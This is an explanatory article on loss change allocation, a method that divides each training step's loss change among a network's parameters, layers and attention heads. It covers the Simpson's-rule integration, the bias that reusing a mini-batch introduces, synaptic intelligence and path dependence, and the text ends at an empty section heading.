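# Loss change allocation: dividing the training loss decrease among layers and attention heads

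## Background: the loss, the training step and the parts of a transformer

Loss change allocation (LCA) is a method for studying how a neural network learns. During training, a single number called the loss falls over many thousands of small steps. LCA divides the change in loss at each step among the network's individual parameters, so that their shares add up to the total change. Lan, Liu and colleagues at Uber's AI laboratory introduced the method in *LCA* (2019), and other researchers have since extended it. Understanding this work requires some terms from training and from the design of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

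### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A small research network has a few hundred thousand, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. The network takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit or a passage of text, and outputs a probability for each possible digit or next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to improve these probabilities.

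The loss measures how bad the network's probabilities are. For classifiers and language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples and measured in nats. A probability of one for the correct answer gives a loss of 0 nats, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. A single training step changes the loss very little. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019) uses the example of a step that takes the loss from 1.85 to 1.84. If the loss is in nats, the geometric mean probability of the correct answer rises from 15.7 to 15.9 percent.

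To know which way to move a parameter, the training program computes the gradient. This is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases while the others stay fixed. An entry of 2 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter against its own entry:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

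Here $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate (or step size), a small number the researcher chooses.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples that changes from step to step. On average the mini-batch gradient agrees with the gradient over the full training set, but the gradient from any one mini-batch can differ from it, and a step that lowers the loss on the mini-batch can raise it on the rest of the training set. The measured loss, whose change a researcher wants to divide up, therefore need not be the mini-batch loss used to compute the update. Lan and colleagues measured it on the entire training set.

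### What the optimizer adds

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter movements, and few people train large networks with the plain rule above. The oldest addition to it is momentum. The optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients, shrinking the older ones by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and moves the parameters along that sum. *Why Momentum Really Works* compares plain gradient descent to a man walking down a hill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down it. The ball crosses long shallow stretches faster, but it also keeps rolling after the slope turns upward, so momentum introduces oscillations of its own. Lan and colleagues calculate that at the common setting $\beta = 0.9$, the gradients in the sum are on average nine steps old. A parameter can therefore move in the opposite direction to the one its current gradient alone would give, because earlier gradients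 outweigh the current one.

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) also rescales each parameter's movement separately. It keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradient stays at 0.001 therefore moves about as far in each step as one whose gradient stays at 10.

Weight decay shrinks every parameter toward zero by a fixed proportion at each step. One can get a similar effect by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, and for plain SGD the two are equivalent once the learning rate is taken into account. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that for Adam they are not, because the penalty's gradient then passes through Adam's rescaling along with everything else. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the shrinking separate. Apart from a correction that matters only in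 the first steps, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the update in essentially this form:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_2 \nu_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\zeta)\,\theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\nu_{t+1}}}$$

The first line is the momentum, the second is the running average of squared gradients, and $\zeta$ is the strength of the weight decay. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\zeta = 1$, the decay multiplies each parameter by 0.999 per step, which alone would shrink it by about 63 percent in a thousand steps. The decay term contains no gradient, so it can push a parameter in a direction that raises the loss.

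*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as still the standard optimizer for language models, but many developers have moved to a newer one, Muon, for the initial large-scale training. AdamW treats a weight matrix as a collection of separate numbers, while Muon works on the whole matrix and adjusts the momentum so that the update spreads evenly over the matrix's directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted Muon. Runs with Muon generally use AdamW too, so different parts of the network follow different update rules. In the experiments of *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), for example, Muon updates the hidden weight matrices and AdamW updates the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

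### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector at every position in the text, computes an update, and adds it to the vector. This addition is the residual connection, and the running total is the residual stream. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the embedding plus the sum of the contributions of the layers so far. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

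A layer has two blocks. The first, attention, moves information between positions, and consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices:

- The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from. The head multiplies the stream at the current position by the query matrix and the stream at each available position by the key matrix, then compares the results. A close match gives that position a large weight, and the weights sum to one.
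- The value matrix determines what information the head takes from those positions, and the output matrix determines how the head writes it back into the stream.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so it is natural to treat each head as a unit and to sum any per-parameter quantity over the head's four matrices.

The second block, the feed-forward block or MLP, works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and a second matrix returns it to its original size. Normalization steps, which have few parameters, keep the numbers in the stream at a workable scale.

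In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with two layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Each head has four matrices of 32 × 128 = 4,096 parameters, or 16,384 in total, so the four heads in a layer have 65,536. A feed-forward block with the usual fourfold expansion has 131,072. The two layers together have about 393,000 parameters, consistent with the roughly 400,000 non-embedding parameters that the paper reports. The feed-forward blocks therefore hold two thirds of the layers' parameters.

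Current models vary this design. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share key and value matrices, so those parameters don't belong to any one head. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many blocks, only a few of which process a given token.

### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The slope changes as the parameters move, and curvature is how fast it changes. If a network had only one parameter, the second derivative would describe the curvature with a single number. With many parameters, moving any one of them can change the gradient entry of every other. The Hessian is the matrix of all these rates of change. For a network of 400,000 parameters it has 160 billion entries, so researchers rarely compute it in full. They usually work with the few directions in which the loss curves most strongly.

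The standard picture of the loss surface is a long valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. From a point on one wall, the direction of steepest descent runs mostly across the valley and only slightly along it. A short step in that direction ends lower on the same wall. A longer step crosses the floor and ends on the opposite wall, and a long enough step ends at a higher loss than it started from, even though the loss falls at first.

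Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss whose curvature is 20 across the valley and 1 along it. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1 - 20\eta$. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.09$ the factor is −0.8, so the parameters swing from wall to wall, but each swing is smaller than the last. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the swings grow without limit. If the parameters start one unit from the floor, where the loss is 10, one step changes the loss to 6.4 at the lower learning rate and 14.4 at the higher. Both learning rates make steady progress along the floor. Gradient descent on a valley of this simple shape diverges when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

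Cohen and colleagues found that during gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature typically rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer stretches. They called this regime the edge of stability. *The Road Taken* (2026) documents such an edge across several families of optimizers, at a level that depends on the optimizer. For SGD, Cohen and colleagues saw no single value at which the largest curvature settles. Oscillation along steep directions is common enough in ordinary training that it does not mean a run has gone wrong.

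### Transitions

The network's computation also changes over a training run, and a relatively abrupt change is called a transition. Often the change is the formation of a circuit, a set of heads and feed-forward blocks that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually look for transitions by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at successive points in training. Barez and colleagues caution that behavior and internal workings need not change together. For example, a test score can jump even when the circuit behind it has formed gradually.

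The literature returns to two cases again and again.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "the cat sat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely to follow a second "cat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form abruptly and early in the training of transformers with at least two layers, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models. They also found that each induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that passes on information about the preceding token.

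In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, stays near chance on unseen examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes to them. When Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, it reached near-perfect accuracy on the training equations in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to reach it on the held-out equations.

### What the loss curve leaves out

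Most people follow a training run by watching the loss curve, which can hide changes in specific abilities because it averages over examples. If a new circuit improves the prediction of one token in a thousand by 2 nats, the average falls by 0.002 nats, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The formation of induction heads does produce a small visible bump, but Olsson and colleagues treat that as a sign of how widespread the change is, and expect many other interesting abilities to be microscopic on the curve. A test of one ability avoids this averaging but, like the loss, gives a single score for the whole network. Zhou and colleagues point out that one part of a network might be doing all the learning while another is useless, and the loss would not show this. Checking which parameters moved is not enough either, because a parameter can change a lot in a direction where the loss is flat.

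Lan and colleagues developed loss change allocation to address this problem. For each training step, it calculates each parameter's share of the change in loss by combining the parameter's movement with the slope of the measured loss in that parameter along the way. A parameter is "helping" if its share is negative, meaning it lowered the loss, and "hurting" if its share is positive, meaning it raised the loss. The share is zero if the parameter didn't move or if the slope was zero where it moved. The shares have the same unit as the loss (nats for cross-entropy) and sum to the real change in loss, apart from a small numerical error, so a researcher can add them up over a layer, an attention head or a stretch of training. The method is considerably slower than training itself because it needs gradients over the entire training set at every step. Lan and colleagues applied it only to small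 networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and left transformers to future work.

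## How the loss change of a training step is divided among parameters

Each parameter's share of the loss change in a training step is the gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter, multiplied by the parameter's movement and integrated along the step. Because of this integration, the shares sum to the actual change in loss.

### The path integral

Write $\Delta = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ for the movement of the parameters in step $t$, and picture them sliding along the straight line from the old values to the new. After a fraction $s$ of the way they are at $\theta_t + s\Delta$. As $s$ increases by a tiny amount $ds$, parameter $i$ moves by $\Delta_i\,ds$ and changes the loss by its gradient entry at that point, $g_i$, times this movement. Adding the contributions of all the parameters, and then adding up along the line, gives

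$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) = \sum_i A_{t,i}, \qquad A_{t,i} = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(\theta_t + s\Delta)\, ds$$

$A_{t,i}$ is parameter $i$'s share of the loss change at step $t$. The integral of a function over an interval of length one is its average, so the share equals the parameter's movement times the average slope of the loss with respect to that parameter along the path. The derivation is exact up to this point.

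Lan and colleagues start from the same identity for a whole training run. In the notation used here, it reads

$$\sum_i \int_C g_i(\theta)\, d\theta_i = L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0)$$

where $C$ is a path from the initial parameters to the final ones. Every path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, though the split among parameters depends on the path. Lan and colleagues use the one that the optimizer took.

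A program cannot evaluate the gradient at every point of a line, so it has to estimate the average slope from a few points. The simplest choice is to use only the slope at the start of the step. This gives the first-order estimate:

$$A_{t,i} \approx g_i(\theta_t)\, \Delta_i$$

The first-order estimate of the total loss change is the dot product of the gradient and the parameter movement, which is the sum of each parameter's gradient times its movement. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) writes this sum as the length of the movement times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, and plots the three factors through the training of language models of different sizes. The total can be small because the parameters barely moved, the loss was flat, or the parameters moved at nearly a right angle to the gradient.

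The first-order estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant during the step. Lan and colleagues therefore use three gradients, at the start, the middle and the end, with weights 1, 4 and 1:

$$A_{t,i} \approx \frac{\Delta_i}{6}\left[\, g_i(\theta_t) + 4\, g_i\!\left(\theta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\right) + g_i(\theta_{t+1}) \right]$$

This is Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola to the three slopes and averages it. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations, gives the same weights here. The rule is exact for any loss that is quadratic in the parameters, and for somewhat more complicated ones too.

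### A worked example

Take a network with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10x^2 + y^2\right)$$

The loss $L(x, y) = 5x^2 + 0.5y^2$ has curvature 10 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction. At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 5.5 and the gradient is (10, 1). One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.15 changes $x$ by −1.5 and $y$ by −0.15. The loss at the new point (−0.5, 0.85) is 1.61125, so the true change in loss is −3.88875.

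| Learning rate | Parameter | Movement | Slope at start, middle, end | First-order share | Simpson share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | x | −1.5 | 10, 2.5, −5 | −15 | −3.75 |
| 0.15 | y | −0.15 | 1, 0.925, 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.13875 |
| 0.21 | x | −2.1 | 10, −0.5, −11 | −21 | +1.05 |
| 0.21 | y | −0.21 | 1, 0.895, 0.79 | −0.21 | −0.18795 |

At the lower learning rate, the first-order shares sum to −15.15, which is impossible because the loss started at 5.5 and cannot go below zero. The Simpson shares sum to exactly −3.88875. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from $x$, which passes the minimum at $x = 0$ partway through the step. Moving $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the loss by 5, and continuing to −0.5 raises it by 1.25, for a net change of −3.75. The first-order estimate applies the initial slope of 10 to the whole distance, so it misses the increase after the minimum.

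At a learning rate of 0.21, the first-order estimate gets the sign of $x$'s share wrong. The step carries $x$ past the minimum to −1.1, where its contribution to the loss is higher than at the start, so its true share is +1.05. The first-order estimate is −21, which would mean that $x$ greatly reduced the loss. The total loss rises by 0.86205 in this step, and only the Simpson shares show that $x$ caused the rise while $y$ still reduced the loss.

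The general rule for a single parameter with slope $g$ and constant curvature $h$ is short. Under gradient descent the first-order share is $-\eta g^2$, and the true share is

$$-\eta g^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

With $\eta h = 1.5$ the bracket equals one quarter, so the first-order share is four times too large. With $\eta h = 2$ the true share is zero, and above 2 it is positive. In full-batch gradient descent, the highest curvature tends to stay near $2/\eta$, the edge of stability. A first-order share can therefore be wrong by any factor, and can have the wrong sign, in the directions of highest curvature of an ordinary training run.

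### The procedure and its accuracy

For each training step the calculation runs as follows:

1. Let the optimizer take its usual step, and record the movement $\Delta$ of every parameter.
2. Compute the gradient of the measured loss at the start, the middle and the end of the step. The start gradient is already available as the end gradient of the previous step, so this takes two new gradients.
3. For every parameter, average the three slopes with weights 1, 4 and 1, and multiply the average by the movement. The result is the parameter's share.
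4. Add up all the shares and compare the sum with the actual change in the measured loss. If the two differ by 0.001 or more, halve the spacing: add gradients at one quarter and three quarters of the way, use the weights 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1 divided by 12, and check again.
5. To get the share of a layer or an attention head, add up the shares of its parameters. To get the share for a stretch of training, add up over the steps.

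The movement in the first item reflects everything that moved the parameters, including momentum, Adam's rescaling and weight decay. The method therefore works with any optimizer, even one whose update rule is unknown. Lan and colleagues used the threshold of 0.001 and kept the accumulated error at the end of training below 1 percent. They tried three other integration rules (trapezoid, midpoint and Boole's) and found that Simpson's rule worked best for the same amount of computation.

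The check in the fourth item covers only the sum. Two parameters could have errors of opposite sign that cancel, and the sum would still match the loss change. A small total error is good evidence that the integration is fine enough, but it does not strictly limit the error in any one share.

Lan and colleagues compared both estimates with the real loss change for four networks. Two are small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one fully connected and one convolutional (LeNet). The other two, ResNet-20 and AllCNN, are convolutional networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. The errors below are for the total over a whole training run, averaged over three runs. A negative error means that the shares overstate the decrease in loss.

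| Network and optimizer | First-order error | Simpson error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% |
| Fully connected, SGD with momentum | −171% | 0.001% |
| Fully connected, Adam | −75% | 0.004% |
| LeNet, SGD with momentum | −275% | 0.02% |
| LeNet, Adam | −499% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-20, SGD with momentum | −1,190% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-20, Adam | −924% | 0.05% |
| AllCNN, SGD with momentum | −1,372% | 0.14% |
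| AllCNN, Adam | −973% | 0.07% |

First-order totals overstated the loss decrease in all nine configurations, by 75 percent to more than 4,000 percent. In the worst configuration, the error averaged 0.114 nats per step, or about 100 nats over 880 steps, while the network's loss fell by roughly 2.4 nats.

The errors all have the same sign because the loss surface mostly curves upward along training steps. Mini-batch noise makes the errors larger. Suppose $x$ in the worked example is on the valley floor and a noisy mini-batch pushes it by 0.5 in either direction. The slope at the start is zero, so the first-order share is zero, but the loss rises by 1.25. Mini-batch noise may also be why the run without momentum did so badly. It used a learning rate of 0.5, ten times that of the same network with momentum, so each noisy gradient immediately moved the parameters ten times as far.

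Changing the path can also reduce the error. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) smooth the parameters with a moving average over recent steps, which cancels most of the oscillation. They found that the first-order estimate tracks the true loss change well along the smoothed path, and they used it on Llama-type transformers. However, the shares then describe a path the network never took. A layer that raises the loss because it oscillates will look harmless, and oscillation is one of the main things researchers have used loss change allocation to study.

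### Choosing the measured loss

The mini-batches determine how the parameters move, but the slope can come from any differentiable loss, so a researcher can choose which loss's change to divide among the parameters.

Lan and colleagues used the loss on the full training set because they wanted to study training separately from the difference between memorization and generalization. The same calculation on held-out data divides the change in held-out loss among the same parameter movements. A layer with a negative share on the training set and a positive share on held-out data is overfitting, and Lan and colleagues propose this comparison for deciding which layers to regularize. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) computed shares on both training and test data for translation models and found similar patterns across the modules.

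The loss can also be measured on part of the data. Lan and colleagues computed shares for each of the ten digits separately, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) measures the loss on single examples. Averaging a parameter's shares over all examples gives its share on the full dataset, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If a parameter's share is −0.03 on half of the data and +0.01 on the other half, its share on all of the data is −0.01. A parameter whose share is near zero on the full training set may therefore be greatly reducing the loss on one class while increasing it on another.

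If the optimizer minimizes the prediction loss plus a penalty on large weights, the penalty affects how the parameters move. Researchers also include it in the slope if they want to explain the whole objective rather than only the prediction loss. The 2019 experiments used no such penalty, so this choice did not arise.

### Synaptic intelligence, an earlier use of the same integral

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli split the path integral by parameter in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), two years before loss change allocation. They studied catastrophic forgetting, where a network that trains on one task and then on another usually loses its ability at the first. They wanted to find the parameters that mattered for the first task and hold them in place during the second.

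Their method keeps a running sum for each parameter while the network trains on a task:

$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(\theta_t)\, \Delta_{t,i}$$

This is the first-order share added up over the task, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means the parameter helped. When the task ends, the method divides the sum by the square of the distance $d_i$ that the parameter has traveled since the task began:

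$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{d_i^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. During the next task, the program adds the penalty $c\sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2$ to the loss, where $\tilde\theta_i$ is the parameter's value at the end of the previous task and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The valley from the worked example shows why the division makes sense. If the parameters descend from (1, 1) to the bottom in extremely small steps, $x$ lowers the loss by 5 and $y$ lowers it by 0.5. Each travels a distance of 1, so the importances are 5 and 0.5. With $c = 1$ the penalty is $5x^2 + 0.5y^2$. This is exactly the original loss, so the penalty can replace it when the task's data are no longer available. For real networks the match is only approximate, but the penalty reduced forgetting when Zenke and colleagues trained a network on five pairs of digits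 in sequence. The network forgot only a little with the penalty, whereas without it accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance by the end.

Synaptic intelligence adds almost no computation, because it takes the slope from the mini-batch gradient that the optimizer has already computed. Zenke and colleagues warn that noise in this gradient typically makes the importances too large, and that $c$ usually has to be smaller than one to compensate. They used 0.1 in one of their main experiments. Current implementations still work in much the same way. The one in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) records the gradient of the prediction loss on the data used for the step, before adding any penalties and before clipping (scaling down an overly large gradient). It then multiplies this gradient by the parameter's actual movement, which reflects the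 penalties and the clipping.

### The bias from reusing a mini-batch

This shortcut is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which parameters lowered the loss. Let $\hat g_i$ be the slope of parameter $i$ on the current mini-batch. Under plain SGD the movement is $-\eta \hat g_i$, so the first-order share becomes

$$\hat g_i \times (-\eta\, \hat g_i) = -\eta\, \hat g_i^{\,2}$$

A square is never negative, so the share is never positive. Every parameter appears to help at every step, however training is going, so the method can no longer separate helping from hurting. The same happens to first-order shares under full-batch gradient descent, as the example with $x$ at a learning rate of 0.21 showed, but there curvature is the only source of error, and Simpson's rule corrects it. Mini-batches add a second error, which finer integration cannot remove.

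Calculating a parameter's share of the loss change from mini-batch slopes can greatly overstate its contribution. Suppose that a parameter's slope on the full training set is 0.1, and that mini-batches give either 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. At a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter moves by −0.011 or +0.009. Multiplying these movements by the full-data slope gives shares of −0.0011 and +0.0009, which average −0.0001, so the parameter slightly lowers the loss on average. Multiplying them by the mini-batch slopes instead gives −0.0121 and −0.0081, which average −0.0101. This estimate is 101 times the correct value, and both movements now appear to lower the loss. In general, the average excess is the learning rate times the variance of the mini-batch slope, which does not depend on how much the parameter contributed.

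The effect is easy to see in whole networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares the loss before and after a step and finds that it changes much more on the mini-batch used for the step than on the training set or the test set, where the changes are similar. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) measured the bias in synaptic intelligence with Adam as the optimizer and found it to be five to six times as large as the unbiased part. Adam's momentum spreads the influence of each mini-batch over many steps, so a share can be positive, but the current mini-batch still contributes enough to dominate the sum.

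Benzing corrects this by computing the gradient on a second mini-batch, drawn independently of the one used for the step. The noise in this gradient is then unrelated to the movement and averages out. In his experiments, this gave almost the same total as the gradient over the full training set. To analyze loss changes, *Spectral Reach* (2026) similarly uses one mini-batch to produce the movement and the next to measure the loss. Benzing suggested his estimator as a way to apply loss change allocation to larger models with less compute, but noted that the unbiased first-order total still overstates the decrease because a second mini-batch doesn't correct for curvature.

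Benzing also tested whether the bias makes synaptic intelligence worse at preventing forgetting, and found that the method works because of the bias. On a sequence of ten digit tasks, the original method reached an average accuracy of 97.2 percent. Accuracy fell to 96.3 percent with the bias removed, but was again 97.2 percent for a version that used only the bias, multiplying the movements by pure noise. On a sequence of photograph tasks, accuracy was 74.4 percent for the original method, 72.5 percent without the bias and 75.1 percent with only the bias. Benzing argues that the squared noise approximates a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to each parameter, and that this measure is a good guide to which parameters should stay fixed. The success of synaptic intelligence at preventing forgetting is therefore not evidence that its running sums show which parameters lowered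 the loss.

The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that, by the same algebra, a synapse whose updates follow the gradient can estimate its importance by summing the squares of its own weight changes. This would suit a brain, where a synapse has access only to local information. However, the sum is a valid estimate of the synapse's contribution to the loss only when steps are small and gradients are nearly noiseless.

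### Computing and storage costs

Using the whole training set avoids the bias but takes much more compute. If the training set is $N$ times as large as a mini-batch, each full gradient takes about $N$ times as long as a mini-batch gradient, and Simpson's rule needs two full gradients per step. In the table, the first four columns after the network's name give figures that Lan and colleagues report, and the last two give totals for a run, calculated by multiplying those figures.

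| Network | Parameters | Steps | Gradient time per step, one GPU | Storage per step | Gradient time per run | Storage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 84,060 | 880 | 0.4 s | 0.3 MB | 6 minutes | 0.3 GB |
| LeNet | 808,970 | 880 | 2.4 s | 3.5 MB | 35 minutes | 3 GB |
| ResNet-20 | 273,066 | 5,000 | 18–20 s | 1.2 MB | 25–28 hours | 6 GB |
| AllCNN | 1,371,658 | 5,000 | 36–42 s | 6 MB | 50–58 hours | 30 GB |

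Lan and colleagues reduced the running time by splitting the work across four GPUs. The time depends more on the amount of computation than on the number of parameters. ResNet-20 has a third as many parameters as LeNet but takes about eight times as long per step, because a convolutional network applies the same parameters at many positions in the image. Storage grows with the number of parameters, since each parameter's share of the loss change takes up about four bytes. A single step would take up about 7 GB for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, a size to which researchers have since applied the method.

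Storage is the easier problem, because a program that adds up the shares within each layer as it goes stores only about twenty numbers per step for ResNet-20. However, regrouping the shares by neuron or head later requires repeating the calculation.

Zhu and colleagues saved computing time by using a new mini-batch at every step instead of the full dataset. This only doubled the training time of their translation models, transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. They averaged the shares over 15 consecutive steps to reduce noise, and stored one average per group of parameters to save space. They tested the mini-batch method on a sample of 10,000 sentences, which was small enough that they could also compute the gradient over all of the data. The two methods ranked the 15 parameter groups almost identically, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.905, which means they disagreed on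 the order of 5 of the 105 pairs.

The test supports using sampled data to compare large groups of parameters over long stretches of training, but it is weaker evidence on finer questions. Shares can agree in rank but differ in size. Zhu and colleagues also define shares by the first-order formula, so their test covers the sampling error but not the error from curvature. Sampling also makes single shares at single steps very noisy. In the example with slopes of 1.1 and −0.9, an independent second mini-batch gives shares of −0.0121, −0.0081 or +0.0099. They average out to the correct −0.0001, but none is close to it, and the sign is wrong half the time. Averaging over 15 steps reduces this kind of noise by a factor of about four, but it also blurs any event shorter than 15 steps.

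The program can combine sampling with Simpson's rule by computing the start, middle and end gradients on the same fresh mini-batch. The shares then sum almost exactly to the change in loss on that mini-batch, which the program can check with little compute by evaluating the loss before and after the step. This method takes three extra mini-batch gradients per step instead of two, because the next step uses a different mini-batch and cannot reuse the end gradient. Using a fixed sample of a few thousand examples makes reuse possible again, but the shares then describe the loss on that sample, including its peculiarities.

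Problems from skipping the sum check show up in the larger studies. In *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022) recorded shares at every update of 12-layer transformers and summed them by layer and by component within each layer. They give the first-order formula and state the unit as nats. Yet their totals for single components are in the millions, while a model that guesses uniformly among its 32,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.4 nats per token. Summing the loss over all tokens in a batch would inflate the totals, and so would errors in the first-order shares. Comparisons between components may still hold if all the totals are off by the same factor, but the totals cannot be the amounts by which each component lowered the average loss.

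The other way to reduce computation is to skip steps. A researcher can treat the difference between two saved checkpoints as the movement, as Kangaslahti and colleagues do (they also add a second-order term for curvature). Using 100 checkpoints instead of 5,000 steps reduces the number of gradients by a factor of 50, and the method works on any training run with published checkpoints. However, the calculation follows a straight line between checkpoints, while the network took a winding path. The total is still correct if the integration is accurate, but the split among parameters can change, and a parameter that alternately lowered and raised the loss between two checkpoints shows only its net effect. In ResNet-20, parameters reversed direction about once every seven steps, so even closely spaced checkpoints miss most of this motion. Integration is also harder over longer distances, because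 doubling the distance roughly quadruples the first-order error.

Checkpoints can be farther apart when the gradients change more slowly. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) derives a condition for a related score, which measures at each checkpoint whether training is moving the model toward or away from good performance on a fixed dataset. Given a limit on how fast the gradients can change, the score keeps its sign until the next checkpoint if the parameters move a short enough distance, so lower learning rates allow wider spacing. This guarantee may not hold when the training data change between checkpoints, as in reinforcement learning. It also applies only to the score for the whole model, and a single layer's share can change sign even when the total does not.

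## What a share means and what it does not

Unlike the total change in loss, each parameter's share depends on the path between the old and new parameters. Training does not determine that path, so a share depends partly on the training run and partly on the convention chosen for dividing the loss change.

### Why the division depends on the path

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, study how to divide a change in a quantity among the variables that determine it. One of their examples is an advertiser's spending, which equals the number of clicks times the price per click. If clicks rise from 100 to 200 and the price rises from $1 to $3, spending rises by $500. If the clicks change first, they add $100 at the old price, and the price increase then adds $400. If the price changes first, it adds $200 and the clicks then add $300. If both rise together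 at a steady rate, the clicks account for $200 and the price for $300. Each division adds up to $500.

For two variables, the shares along two paths differ by the integral of the mixed second derivative over the area between the paths. For a loss, this derivative is an entry of the Hessian. If it is zero everywhere, every path gives the same shares. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves this for any sum of one-variable functions, such as the loss $5x^2 + 0.5y^2$ in the earlier worked example. In a neural network, the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others, so the shares can depend on the path.

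Lan and colleagues integrate along straight lines between the successive parameter values that the optimizer produces. These lines are a convention, because the optimizer replaces all the values at once and the network never has the values in between. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention to divide a network's predictions among parameters, training examples and steps. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) applies it on a larger scale, with a single straight line from a baseline image-restoration model to a target model.

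A share has the same formula as integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's predictions (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real image and integrates the slope for each pixel along the way. Loss change allocation does this with parameters instead of pixels, starting from their values before the step. Those values are a more obvious starting point than a black image, which is only one of several possible baselines.

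Economists had used this formula since the 1970s under the name Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. To divide the cost of a joint project, the method raises all participants' demands proportionally from zero to their final levels and charges each participant the marginal cost of its own demand along the way. More demand never lowers the cost in that setting, so cost shares are never negative, whereas a parameter's share can be.

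Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two variables that play the same role and change by the same amount. They acknowledge that an average over several paths can also have this property, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states more generally that averages of path methods satisfy the same axioms as single paths. The best-known average is the Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the variables one at a time and averages over every possible order. It can disagree with the straight line. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ by 1. The straight line gives all of this increase to $x_1$, while averaging over orders gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

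### How the straight line divides interactions

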